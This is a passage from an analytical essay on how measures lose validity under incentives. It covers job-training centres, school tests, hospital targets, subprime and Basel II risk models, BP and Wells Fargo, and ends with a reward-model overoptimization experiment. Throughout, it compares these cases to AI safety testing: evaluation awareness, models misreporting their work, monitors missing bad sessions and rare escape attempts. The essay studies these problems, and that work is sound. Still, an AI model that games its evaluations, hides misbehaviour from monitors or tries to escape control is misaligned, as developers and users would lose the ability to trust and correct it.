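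The effort budget fits less well. A model has limited computation for a single answer, so careful checking may compete with other work. But training does not divide a fixed amount of honesty between short tasks and long projects, so learning to report honestly on one might make a model more honest on the other. In that case, *C*₁₂ is negative and the reward helps with both. Experiments are needed to test whether good behavior spreads this way. Wang and Huang call underinvestment inevitable, but their proof rules out this possibility by assuming a shared budget and qualities that the model produces separately.

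Incentives also affect models later than they affect employees. An employee can react as soon as managers announce a bonus, but a frozen model does not change when its developer starts using a score as a release gate. The gate first influences the team, whose training choices then affect the next model.

### What the models predict

A measure should lose more validity as the stakes rise. In the worked example, doubling the reward from 3 to 6 doubles both the score's rise above its unrewarded level, from 4 to 8, and the goal's fall, from 2 to 4. The stakes are bonuses, careers and launch dates for a team, and the weight of the score in training for a model.

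A measure should also decay more when the agent knows more about it. Suppose the team does not know whether the test will cover short tasks or long projects and considers both equally likely. With the same reward of 3, it puts 5 units of effort into each, and the goal rises from 16 to 20 instead of falling to 14. For a model in training, the equivalent of this knowledge is how closely the graded situations resemble the test, whether or not the model could describe the test. After training, it is evaluation awareness, the model's ability to recognize that it is being tested.

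Finally, decay should grow with the share of the goal that goes unmeasured. If the reward on short tasks is 3, a reward of more than 0.6 on long projects would lift the goal above its starting level of 16, so even a weak measure of the neglected work can help a good deal. Wang and Huang expect coverage to shrink as models get more tools, because tools can interact. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one thing that could go wrong, there are 15 things to check with 5 tools and 1,275 with 50. One test per tool would cover a third of them with 5 tools and 4% with 50. This count treats every interaction as equally important and unrelated to the rest, so it probably overstates the problem.

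These models compare behavior before and after people have adjusted, so they don't predict how fast a measure will decay. It would count against them if a measure with high stakes, well-known rules and narrow coverage still tracked an audit measure after years of use, unless researchers could show independently that the measured and unmeasured tasks help each other.

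## Before-and-after studies in public services

To find out whether rewarding a measure makes it less valid, researchers need figures for both the measure and the real goal from before and after the reward began. Agencies seldom have figures for the goal, since an agency that could easily measure its goal would probably have rewarded that instead. Researchers have still made all or part of this comparison in American job training, in schools and in the English health service.

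### Job training and the choice of date

Under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982, more than 620 local centers trained economically disadvantaged Americans for work. The federal government left the centers largely free to choose their trainees and courses, and steered them with performance measures. Congress wanted a return on the money in the form of higher lifetime earnings for trainees. Nobody can observe what trainees would have earned without the training, so the gain has to be estimated. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) reports that an experiment to do this at only 16 centers took seven years and by one estimate cost over $21 million. The Department of Labor therefore used outcomes it could count quickly. The most important one early on was the share of trainees who had a job on the day they officially left the program.

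The stakes were moderate. *The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011) reports that the average award in 1987 was worth 7% of a center's budget and the largest was worth 57%. Centers had to spend at least 70% of an award on training, and there is little evidence that they paid large bonuses. But local politicians boasted of the awards, and managers had few other ways to show they were doing well.

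Centers had up to 90 days after the end of training to report whether a trainee had a job. They could report employed trainees at once and wait to report the others in the hope that they would find work. In a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), Courty and Marschke estimated that this raised the reported employment rate by 11.3 percentage points. The rate was 58.3%, but would have been 47.0% if centers had reported everyone on the day training ended.

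The award depended on passing a yearly standard, which gave centers another reason to choose dates carefully. Suppose the standard is 60%, and a center has reported 100 trainees and has ten more who have finished training but are out of work. If 70 of the 100 had jobs, the center can report all ten and still pass. If 62 had jobs, it can report only three of the ten, because 62 out of 103 is just over 60%, and it will hold back the other seven until next year. If 55 had jobs, it has already failed and may as well report all ten now, so that they do not count against it next year. In practice, centers far above or far below the standard reported unemployed trainees sooner at the end of the year than those close to it.

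Courty and Marschke think this practice made training less effective, though it might have been harmless bookkeeping. Centers were more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the program year, and people who trained in June gained less in earnings. Gains were also lower at the centers that manipulated dates the most. That last finding is weaker evidence, since a badly run center might both train people poorly and worry more about its figures.

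### The 2008 test

If every center had inflated its employment rate by 11 points, the rate would still have ranked the centers correctly. In 2008, Courty and Marschke published a test of whether a reward damages this information about rank.

1. Find a measure that an organization starts to reward, or to reward more heavily, at a known date, and for which earlier data exist.
2. Estimate how closely the measure went with the goal before that date. This can be a correlation, or the slope of a regression of the goal on the measure.
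3. Make the same estimate for the period after the date.
4. If the association has fallen, the measure is distorted. People have found ways to raise it that do less for the goal than the work that used to raise it.
5. Check the covariance too. If it has fallen, and incentives overall have not become weaker, then some people are gaming in the strict sense, which means raising the measure by actions that are useless or harmful to the goal. If only the correlation has fallen, they may be doing useful work in the wrong proportions.

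The test detects distortion only to the extent that people respond differently from one another. Consider the three imaginary AI teams from the discussion of incentives. When the least proud team cares most about the reward, the correlation between score and value to users drops from 1 to −0.97 and the covariance turns negative, so the test would detect gaming. If all three teams care equally, the correlation stays at 1 and the test would miss the harm.

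Courty and Marschke tested for distortion using one of the largest changes in the job-training system, when the program began to reward employment and earnings three months after trainees left. They found evidence consistent with distortion, which Sloof and van Praag describe as weak support. Some centers seem to have offered quick fixes, such as transportation allowances, that helped people stay employed until the day of the follow-up, which could explain any distortion.

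Sloof and van Praag also point out that a correlation can fall partly by chance. An organization may adopt a measure because it has recently tracked the goal unusually well, and some of that will have been luck that does not last. They propose comparing adopters with similar organizations that did not adopt the measure. This problem matters most for firms, which choose their own measures, and less for training centers, because Washington imposed theirs.

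An AI developer could run the same test with a safety score as the measure and behavior after release as the goal, but it would need many models, whereas Courty and Marschke could draw on a program with hundreds of centers. Suppose gaming lowers the correlation from 0.89 to 0.67, as in the earlier calculation. Even if the developer could observe behavior perfectly, it would need about 40 models from before the score began to count and 40 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

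### Were the measures ever any good?

A weak correlation under a reward does not show that the reward weakened it. In *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) used data from the experiment at the 16 centers, which had given some accepted applicants access to training and denied it to others for 18 months. They calculated the gain from training, which is the difference between these two groups, for 43 overlapping subgroups defined by characteristics such as age, schooling and recent employment. They then checked whether the subgroups that scored best on the short-run measures had also gained the most.

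No measure explained more than about 12% of the variation in gains. The one that explained the most was women's hourly wage on leaving the program, and higher wages went with smaller gains. Each extra dollar an hour went with a gain in time employed that was 1.8 percentage points smaller over the first 18 months. The measures did best among men, where groups with more people employed on leaving tended to gain somewhat more. Measuring three months later usually weakened the relation.

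In *The Performance of Performance Standards*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) suggest that perverse relations arise partly because training encourages some people to go on to more training or schooling, which lowers their earnings now and raises them later. A person who would have found a good job anyway also looks like a success for the center.

The 12% probably understates how good the measures were, because small groups give noisy estimates of the gain and no measure can predict noise. But four of six other studies that made similar comparisons reached much the same conclusion, and the other two had mixed results. I would still hesitate to call this running down, because all the data come from years when the measures already carried rewards. The measures may have been equally poor from the start.

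The centers had the same reason for cream skimming, or passing over the hardest cases, as the job agencies that van Thiel and Leeuw describe. If training leaves people's order in the earnings distribution unchanged, which is a strong assumption, women in the bottom fifth gained nothing over 18 months, while those between the bottom fifth and the top tenth gained roughly $800 each. Cream skimming therefore reduced total earnings only a little, less than critics feared, and may have slightly increased them. It may still have been unfair, since the law directed centers to serve both those who could benefit and those most in need. Heckman and colleagues could not tell whether the rewards also made staff work harder, which might have helped every trainee.

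Newer studies of employment services also found gaming with modest consequences. In the early 2000s, Dutch agencies moved from contracts that paid partly for results to contracts that paid only for results. *Cream-skimming, parking and other intended and unintended effects* reports that private providers picked easier clients and gamed the rules in other ways, with little effect on outcomes. Paying only for results appears to have increased job placements among more employable clients, but their jobs did not last longer.

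*Performance Pay for Labor Market Program Providers* (Hernaes, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 4,898 unemployed people. Providers earned performance pay for 37% of them and an hourly rate for the rest. After 12 months, the results ruled out a difference of more than €5 in monthly earnings or one percentage point in employment. Hernaes also found no sign that effects differed between types of participant, as they might have if providers had concentrated on the easy ones. A substantial reward sometimes changes very little, in this case perhaps because providers have little influence over who finds work.

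### Familiar and unfamiliar school tests

School tests are easier to audit, because researchers can give pupils a different test. Daniel Koretz, Robert Linn, Stephen Dunbar and Lorrie Shepard did this in a large American school district for *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (1991). When the district switched from one commercial test to another in 1987, third-graders' average mathematics score fell by about half a school year. By 1990 the average on the new test had risen to the 1986 level. Koretz and colleagues then gave the old test to a random sample of classrooms, and the pupils scored about half a school year lower than the district's pupils had in 1986.

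Official results therefore implied that third-graders knew as much mathematics in 1990 as in 1986, but the 1990 pupils scored clearly lower than the 1986 pupils on the same test. Either the later pupils knew less mathematics, or much of the 1986 score came from familiarity with the test. Familiarity is the more likely explanation because scores dropped suddenly in 1987, and a district's third-graders are unlikely to lose half a year of mathematics from one spring to the next.

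This can happen without anyone cheating. A test can cover only part of the curriculum, and it tends to cover similar parts in a similar format every year. Suppose a curriculum has 100 skills, the test covers 40 of them, and pupils have mastered 60% of both the tested and the untested skills. Teachers learn what the test covers and spend more time on it. Mastery of the tested skills rises to 75%, and mastery of the other 60 skills falls to 50%. The score has risen from 60 to 75, but pupils still know 60% of the curriculum, because 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 50 = 60. If the district brings in a new test of 40 skills chosen at random from the 100, the expected score is 60 again. It will climb back toward 75 as teachers learn what the new test covers.

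A drop in scores on a new test does not by itself prove that the old scores were inflated, because the new test may be harder or its publisher may have set its scale using stronger pupils. This is why giving the old test again was important. A developer that replaces a deception test faces the same ambiguity if its model looks less honest on the new one.

Kentucky created stronger incentives in the early 1990s, when it introduced its own test and gave schools cash rewards based on the results. In *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Koretz and Sheila Barron (1998) compared gains on this test with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that samples pupils and has no consequences for schools. In mathematics, the gains on the state test were roughly four times as large. The tests do not cover exactly the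 same material, which may explain some of the difference. But Kentucky had modeled its test partly on the federal one, so it is hard to explain such a large gap by content alone.

In 1996–97, Chicago began holding schools and pupils accountable for test results. Brian Jacob (2005), as described in a review by Heckman and colleagues, found that mathematics and reading scores rose sharply. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education, held some back a grade as a precaution, and took time from science and social studies, which had low stakes. Jacob found no matching improvement among younger pupils on a state test that carried no stakes.

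### Teachers who changed the answers

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, searched years of Chicago test results for two signs that teachers had cheated. One was a class whose scores jumped in one year and fell back the next. The other was an odd pattern on the answer sheets, such as many pupils giving the same string of answers to consecutive questions. Either can happen by chance or through good teaching, but the two should rarely occur together unless somebody has tampered with the sheets. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that it became more common when incentives grew even slightly stronger.

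In 2002 the city let Jacob and Levitt check their method, retesting more than a hundred classrooms under supervision. Scores in the suspected classrooms fell by over a full grade level, while classrooms with large gains but no suspicious answers mostly kept those gains. This is unusually good evidence because Jacob and Levitt had identified the suspected classrooms before the retest.

Cheating on this scale explains little of the score inflation that other researchers have found. If cheating raised scores by a full school year in 5% of classes, the district's average would rise by only a twentieth of a year, about a tenth of the gap that Koretz and colleagues measured in the district they studied. Ordinary teaching toward the test more likely explains most of the inflation.

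Accountability has also produced gains that an audit measure confirmed. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required all American states to test pupils and act against schools with poor results. Some states already had such systems, so Thomas Dee and Jacob (2011), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, used them as a comparison group. They judged success by the federal test. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-graders' mathematics scores by 0.23 standard deviations, a respectable gain for a school policy, but they found no improvement in fourth-grade reading.

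### English waiting times

English hospitals responded to the two-year limit on waits for an operation by postponing first consultations, and the government then limited the wait for a first appointment too. Bristol Eye Hospital met that target by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) analyzes the period when the government gave each hospital and ambulance organization a public yearly rating of zero to three stars. Chief executives with bad ratings could lose their jobs. Reported waiting times fell a great deal. Bevan and Hood argue that a system like this assumes that the measured part of the service can stand for the whole and that managers cannot game the measures, and they found both assumptions doubtful.

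Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. At some services, many recorded times fell just below eight minutes and very few just above. Inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" their times. Some emergency departments kept patients waiting in ambulances outside so that the clock would not start until staff were ready. In independent surveys, patients reported longer waits than the hospitals did. Heckman and colleagues cite Bevan and Hood's article for its description of "hitting the target and missing the point". Bevan and Hood complained that nobody could tell how much of the reported improvement was real, because the government did not systematically audit the figures, but they did not conclude that it was fake.

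Carol Propper and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared England with Scotland, which did not enforce its targets in the same way. They found that the English targets shortened waits for planned treatment, and they found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored work or discharged patients in worse health.

Steven Kelman and John Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, studied the rule that emergency departments should deal with 98% of patients within four hours. They listed the harmful responses that critics had predicted, including gaming and the neglect of other work, and looked for each in hospitals' data. Kelman and Friedman found that waits had fallen sharply, and they found no evidence of any of the predicted harms.

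That verdict may be a little too favorable. Patients' departures clustered just before the four-hour mark, and Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye (2018) used this clustering in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* to estimate the rule's effects. Doctors admitted more patients to hospital wards, which is costly and was one of the feared distortions. But the rule also cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and their mortality by 14%. The researchers attribute the lower mortality mainly to the shorter waits. Clustering just inside a threshold, which looks like a sign of gaming, can therefore accompany a large improvement in an outcome the target did not cover.

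Results were worse for American hospitals that had to publish death rates. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that providers avoided severely ill patients after these report cards were introduced. Heckman and colleagues summarize the overall effect on welfare as negative. Shorter waits are part of what a waiting-time target is meant to achieve, but a surgeon can lower a death rate without treating anyone better, by turning away the patients most likely to die.

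Ed Gerrish (2016) pooled 2,188 estimates from 49 studies in *The Impact of Performance Management on Performance in Public Organizations*. The average effect was positive but small, and it was two to three times as large where organizations followed recommended practices. Inflated scores could have raised this average if the studies measured outcomes with the same indicators that were rewarded. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that targets generally backfire.

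### How fast the measures decayed

The speed of decay is much less certain than the fact that it happens. In the district that Koretz and colleagues studied, scores on the new test took three years to regain half a school year. If pupils' real knowledge stayed the same, scores became inflated by about a sixth of a school year each year. Kentucky's measure decayed faster. Fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while scores on the federal test did not change.

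These rates come from comparisons at two or three dates, which can't show how validity changed in between. Validity might drop as soon as a reward begins and then hold steady, or it might slip a little every year. Courty and Marschke's test also compares only a before and an after. To tell these patterns apart, researchers would need a yearly audit measure and an indicator that stays the same, but agencies change their indicators. The Department of Labor repeatedly revised its job-training measures, and health authorities withdrew some of theirs.

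It is also unclear how common decay is. Researchers are more likely to study a measure that somebody already suspects, and they may never study one that works for twenty years. The English four-hour figure is a partial exception. It stayed high for years after its rapid rise, and the government relaxed the standard to 95% in 2010. As emergency departments became more crowded over the following decade, the figure fell well below 95%. It still reflected a real deterioration more than ten years after the target was introduced, although the star ratings that first enforced the target ended in 2005.

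## Statistical studies and case reports from firms

Lenders eventually find out how good their measures were, which most public agencies never do. Borrowers repay or default, usually within a few years, and the outcomes are recorded. Researchers can therefore compare a credit model's predicted defaults with the actual ones across hundreds of thousands of loans, and see how the errors changed when incentives changed.

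### Subprime mortgages

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, made this comparison for American subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with blemished credit records. Between 1997 and 2006, the share of new subprime loans that lenders securitized, or sold to investors in large pools, grew from about 30% to almost 85%.

A lender can have two kinds of information about an applicant. Hard information is anything an outsider can verify, such as the credit score or the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value). Soft information is what a loan officer learns from an interview or a close look at the file, for instance that the applicant may soon lose a job or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Gathering soft information takes time, but a lender that keeps the loan has a reason to do it, because it loses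 money if the borrower defaults. Investors who buy loans cannot verify soft information, so the price they pay depends only on hard information. A lender that expects to sell the loan therefore has little reason to gather soft information.

Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and want the same loan. Eighty of them have a 5% chance of default, and the other twenty have insecure jobs and a 40% chance. If a loan officer interviews everyone and turns the twenty away, 5% of the loans default, and a statistician who builds a model from these loans will predict a 5% default rate. Once the lender stops interviewing, all 100 applicants get loans and 12% of them default. The credit scores are as accurate as before and nobody has falsified anything, but the model still predicts 5%, which is less than half the actual rate.

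If lenders were dropping soft information, interest rates should have come to depend more on hard information. According to the 2009 working paper, credit score and loan-to-value ratio together explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. Credit scores may also have become more informative over the decade, but that alone would not make models worse at predicting default.

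Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans made from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict defaults within two years on later loans. It predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001 to 2006, by a growing margin. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, while the model had predicted about 6%. The errors were largest among borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments, where a lender would have learned the most from soft information. From 2003, the errors were also larger for borrowers who had given little proof of income. The model also became worse at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not.

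This method might find errors in any period, so Rajan and colleagues ran a placebo test. They predicted defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, when securitization was still fairly low, using only data from earlier years' loans. The errors averaged about zero.

The obvious rival explanation is that many borrowers defaulted because house prices fell. To control for this, Rajan and colleagues gave the model the actual change in house prices in the borrower's state over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known. The table shows by how many percentage points each version of the model underpredicted defaults.

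| Version of the model | Loans from 2005 | Loans from 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted once, on 1997–2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Refitted each year on all earlier loans | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted, with later house prices known | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Roughly half of the error in the refitted model remained after controlling for state average house prices. House prices may still explain some of the rest, because a state average hides local collapses. The loans from 2001 to 2004 are better evidence, since national prices had not yet fallen when those borrowers defaulted, and adding house prices to the model hardly changed the errors. The data do not include how much each lender sold, so the study could not compare lenders that sold most of their loans with lenders that kept them. Its evidence that securitization caused the errors is mainly the pattern of which borrowers the model got wrong.

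The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), again found that a model from the early period underpredicted defaults in the later one. It also found that the interest rate on a loan became a worse predictor of default as securitization increased. This fits the proposed mechanism, because a lender that doesn't ask whether a borrower's job is insecure cannot charge a higher rate for that risk. The episode is an instance of the Lucas critique, and it was fairly predictable because the theory indicates in advance which borrowers the model will misjudge.

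Refitting the model every year removed only about 40% of the error, because lenders were still changing their behavior. An AI developer that recalibrates a safety test against the behavior of its released models should expect a similar lag.

A developer's published scores resemble hard information, while the impressions of staff who have worked with a model for weeks resemble soft information. If release decisions and the developer's reputation come to depend on the scores alone, the developer has less reason to collect those impressions or to hold back a model because of them. Models with a given score would then behave worse than earlier models with the same score, even if nobody had trained on the test or changed it.

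### German banks that rated their own loans

Subprime lenders responded to default models that other firms had built, whereas large German banks built their own. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. From 2007, international rules known as Basel II let banks use their own statistical models, with a supervisor's approval, to calculate how much capital each loan required. The lower a bank's estimate of the chance that a borrower would default within a year, the less capital it needed.

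Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied the 45 German banks that chose this approach in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021). Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time over several years, so during that time a bank's estimates set the capital for some of its loans but not for others. The bank had to report estimates for both. The estimates that did not set capital are close to an audit measure, because the same banks were estimating the same quantity with no immediate reward for a low figure.

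| Averages, 2008–2012 | Estimate sets capital | Estimate does not set capital |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Loans that defaulted | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The two groups of loans went to different borrowers, which might explain the gap. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at firms that had borrowed from two of these banks, one that already used its estimate to set capital and one that did not yet. For the same firm in the same year, the estimates used to set capital were 22 to 29% lower. Both banks were estimating the same firm's chance of default, so differences between borrowers cannot explain this result. They calculate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital if they had used actual default rates, an increase of 76% for the unsecured part of these loans.

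Estimates were also lower where banks had more to gain. Banks with little spare capital gave lower estimates for the same firm than better-funded banks. Under the capital formula, lowering an estimate slightly saves the most capital on loans that already look safe. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the average estimate was 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted. Part of that gap reflects the regressional form of Goodhart's law, since the lowest estimates include many that are too low by chance. But chance errors should also make the highest estimates too high, and in the quarter of loans with the highest estimates, defaults still exceeded the estimates by about a fifth.

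Most of the error came from new loans. Banks understated the risk of loans made in the year after the reform by 0.8 percentage points more, measured in 2009, than the risk of loans made in the year before. They don't seem to have lowered their estimates for existing customers, perhaps because supervisors would have noticed. Those estimates did not change significantly when a portfolio moved to the new rules.

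This could also have happened without any bank cheating. Suppose three banks estimate a firm's chance of default at 1%, 2% and 3%, and the truth is 2%. The bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital, so it can offer the cheapest loan and win the customer, and the estimate that goes on record is 1%. Behn and colleagues cannot rule out this explanation. They point to interest rates as evidence that the banks knew their estimates were too low, because the same firm paid higher rates on the loans that its bank had reported as safer. They could work out interest rates for only a small part of the sample, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison of estimates.

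The models used to set capital were slightly better at separating future defaulters from other borrowers than the models still awaiting approval. Their estimates of the level of default risk were wrong, but a supervisor who checked only how they ranked borrowers would have found no problem. Similarly, an AI safety score might correctly show that a new model is more honest than the last one while greatly understating how often both mislead people.

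Supervisors had trouble seeing the error because they examined one model at a time. Suppose a model covers 1,000 loans and predicts 18 defaults, and 26 occur. A sound model would underpredict by at least this much about 4% of the time, so a supervisor checking 500 sound models should expect about 20 false alarms. Behn and colleagues could pool almost 240,000 yearly observations, and in a sample of that size the same proportional gap is far too large to be chance. They could also estimate interest rates, which supervisors did not see.

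Of the evidence from outside AI, this study comes closest to the situation of a developer that grades its own models. The bank designed the measure, supplied the inputs, reported the result and benefited when the result was good. An outside body approved the method but knew less than the bank. A developer is in much the same position with its own safety tests. Outside evaluators, when developers allow them in, are also at a disadvantage. Apollo Research, for example, had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

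Errors could be larger and last longer in AI than in banking. German supervisors could refuse to approve a bank's risk model, and loan defaults are easy to count, whereas much of what a released AI model does wrong may go unnoticed. On the other hand, a bank saved money on every loan whose risk it understated, while a developer has less to gain from a better score once its model has qualified for release.

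The study also suggests an experiment a developer could run. Two teams would separately estimate how often the same model misreports its work, and only one team's figure would count toward the release decision. If that figure were regularly lower, the developer could estimate from the gap how much its incentives were distorting the score.

### What inquiries can add

Statistical studies of this kind can show that a measure was systematically wrong in a predictable direction, but they reveal very little about the people who relied on it. Behn and colleagues cannot tell whether anyone at the banks objected to the low estimates, or what answer the objectors got. Official investigators can find this out from emails and witnesses, so their inquiries are the best evidence on how people keep trusting a number despite warnings.

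Inquiries take place only when something has gone badly wrong. Suppose 100 firms ignore similar warnings about a favorite indicator and two of them have disasters. Investigators will study those two, and their readers may conclude that ignoring such warnings usually ends in disaster, although it did so at only 2% of the firms. The warnings also look clearer afterwards, because investigators know which ones to search for. The following two cases can therefore show how trust in an indicator can survive warnings, but not how often that trust is misplaced.

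### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. At the urging of the US Chemical Safety Board, BP formed and funded an outside panel, chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, to examine its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) concentrated on process safety, which EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* defines as preventing leaks, equipment failures, excess pressure, corrosion and similar problems. Personal safety covers accidents such as slips and falls.

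BP had greatly improved its personal injury rates before the explosion. In a statement quoted by CBS News, the panel concluded that BP had mistakenly taken this improvement as a sign that process safety was acceptable. The injury rate was probably still a fair measure of personal safety, and improving it was an achievement. But it had never been a valid measure of process safety, because wearing gloves and holding the handrail don't stop a pipe from corroding.

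Explosions are too rare for BP to have corrected the mistake just by waiting for them. A refinery with a one-in-ten chance of a major explosion each year has a 59% chance of going five years without one, compared with 84% for a refinery with a one-in-thirty chance. Five years without an explosion are therefore only weak evidence that a site is the safer kind. Injuries are a tempting substitute because they happen often enough to chart monthly.

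People close to the equipment saw some of the other warning signs. Three workers died at Texas City in 2004. The refinery's manager commissioned a survey of workers, and in January 2005 the consulting firm Telos reported that they were exceptionally afraid of a catastrophic accident. After the explosion, technical consultants working for the panel found overdue equipment tests and dangerously thin pipes that nobody had dealt with, according to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries*. They also found that BP had failed to learn from near misses at all five refineries. Four of the five had not had a disaster like the one at Texas City, so such faults are dangerous but do not lead to a catastrophe everywhere within a few years.

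In its summary of the findings, the US Department of Energy (2007) notes that BP did not hold managers accountable for process safety or build it into their decisions. This is partly why the injury rate remained trusted. Communication between managers and workers was also poor, so workers' fears did not easily reach the people who read the injury charts. Those people saw an improving rate that managers could influence, alongside scattered bad news about risks that nobody tracked as carefully.

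AI developers can make the same mistake. Models tell small lies about their work often enough for a developer to count them, but a serious attempt to escape human control would be very rare. A drop in small lies is an improvement, but it is evidence about the risk of an escape attempt only if the two have a common cause. The drop itself doesn't show whether they do.

### Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo judged its branches by how many products they sold, such as checking accounts and credit cards. According to the US Department of Justice, Wells Fargo published its cross-sell metric, the average number of products per household, from at least 2000 until 2016 and presented the metric's growth to investors as proof that its strategy was working. The SEC, the US securities regulator, points out that Wells Fargo described the metric in public reports as a count of products that customers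 used.

Holmstrom argues that tightening goals led Wells Fargo staff to open accounts nobody had asked for. The bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which its independent directors commissioned, gives a similar explanation. Senior managers set goals that they expected only half of the regions to meet. Each year's goal also built on the previous year's sales, including the worthless ones. Suppose a branch opens 100 accounts, of which 80 are useful to customers, and demand for useful accounts stays flat. If the goal rises by 5% a year, after five years the branch must open about 128 accounts, of which 48 will be worthless. The worthless share will have risen from 20% to 37%, even though staff have no new temptation to cheat.

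A developer could create a similar ratchet by requiring each model to score at least as well as the one before. This rule is sensible, and a comparison of this kind counted against GPT-6.1 Astra. But if gaming has inflated one model's score, the next model must either improve enough to match the inflated score or be gamed as well.

Many people at Wells Fargo saw early signs that the sales figures were unreliable. In 2004 an internal investigator reported that cases of staff gaming their sales figures had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch network, wrote to a colleague that year that looking at one metric alone would encourage "low value, unfunded bad cross sell". By 2012, regional heads were telling Tolstedt and her staff that the sales goals produced junk accounts. The West Coast leaders wanted the bank to stop rewarding staff for selling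 customers a second checking account.

The bank had something like an audit measure in the funding rate, the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum. This rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, while the cross-sell metric kept rising. But from 2010, district managers risked losing part of their bonus if the funding rate fell below 85%. Arizona's regional head told a subordinate to stay above the local guideline of 87.5% but warned of the "opportunity costs" of having every account funded. Some employees moved customers' money between accounts without permission so that new accounts would appear funded. Consultants later identified about 1.5 million accounts where this might have happened. The funding rate rose above 95% by 2016. The recovery was probably largely real, because the number of suspect accounts fell steadily from late 2013 to mid-2015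 and the bank had eased its goals.

Fake accounts seem to have raised the cross-sell metric less than descriptions of the scandal often suggest. For accounts opened between May 2011 and July 2015, the directors' consultants recalculated the metric without any unfunded accounts, accounts with suspect funding or credit cards that customers might not have authorized. This never lowered it by more than 0.04 in any quarter, from a level of about 6. The SEC nevertheless concluded that unused, unneeded or unauthorized products had inflated the metric. The two findings are compatible because the SEC looked at a longer period and a broader category, which includes accounts that customers had agreed to and then ignored. In a separate complaint against Tolstedt, the SEC alleged that unused accounts sometimes stayed in the count for years.

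Staff may have misused the accounts of a great many customers, yet correcting for this changed the cross-sell average by less than 1%, so nobody could have detected the abuse by watching that metric. An AI model's average misbehavior rate could likewise barely change if the model committed a small number of very serious acts.

The bank kept relying on the metric partly because the strategy behind it made money. According to the OCC, the federal regulator of national banks, the sales pressure increased legitimate sales as well as illegitimate ones. Senior managers feared losing the legitimate sales if they tightened the rules, and they treated the regional heads' objections as bargaining over targets. Good survey results reassured the chief executive, John Stumpf. But some employees had entered false phone numbers for customers who might give a poor rating, which kept at least a few bad answers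 out of the surveys.

Stumpf and other leaders also took comfort from the number of people they fired. The bank was dismissing about 1% of its branch staff each year for sales abuses, and Stumpf reasoned that the other 99% must be doing their jobs properly. But the 1% included only those who had been caught. If the bank caught one offender in five, 5% of the staff were cheating in any given year. A developer whose monitor flagged 1% of a model's sessions could make the same mistake by treating the other 99% as clean without estimating how many bad sessions the monitor missed.

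The directors found that lawyers, auditors and personnel staff had mostly dealt with complaints one at a time, and that nobody had combined them. Tolstedt's division also kept the totals from the board. In May 2015 a board committee asked for the number of dismissals across the division and received a presentation that mentioned 230. The board learned the full figure, about 5,300 over five years, from the bank's settlements with the authorities in September 2016. The directors were partly judging their own conduct, and Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, so their account may blame Tolstedt's division too much. They do acknowledge that the board should have demanded more detail and, in 2015, pressed harder for a change of leadership.

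## Experiments on AI models that are trained or told about a test

Researchers can train an AI model for longer on a score, or repeat a test with one sentence added to the instructions, while keeping everything else the same. They can therefore be fairly confident that their change caused any difference in behavior. Nobody can run a similar experiment on the Wells Fargo scandal, because that would mean rerunning the years before it with lower sales goals to see how many unwanted accounts staff would have opened.

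### Training on a score for too long

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI ran an early experiment of this kind on reward models, which they described in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people would prefer. Developers train chatbots on its scores because asking people about every answer would be far too expensive.

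Checking those scores against people would have been expensive too, so Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of people and treated its scores, called gold scores, as the truth. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the comparisons to train smaller reward models, called proxies. They then looked for answers that a proxy would score highly, either by having a language model write many answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, or by using reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself to write such answers.

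Under both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, leveled off and then fell. When Gao and colleagues kept the best of many answers, the gold score followed this formula:

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

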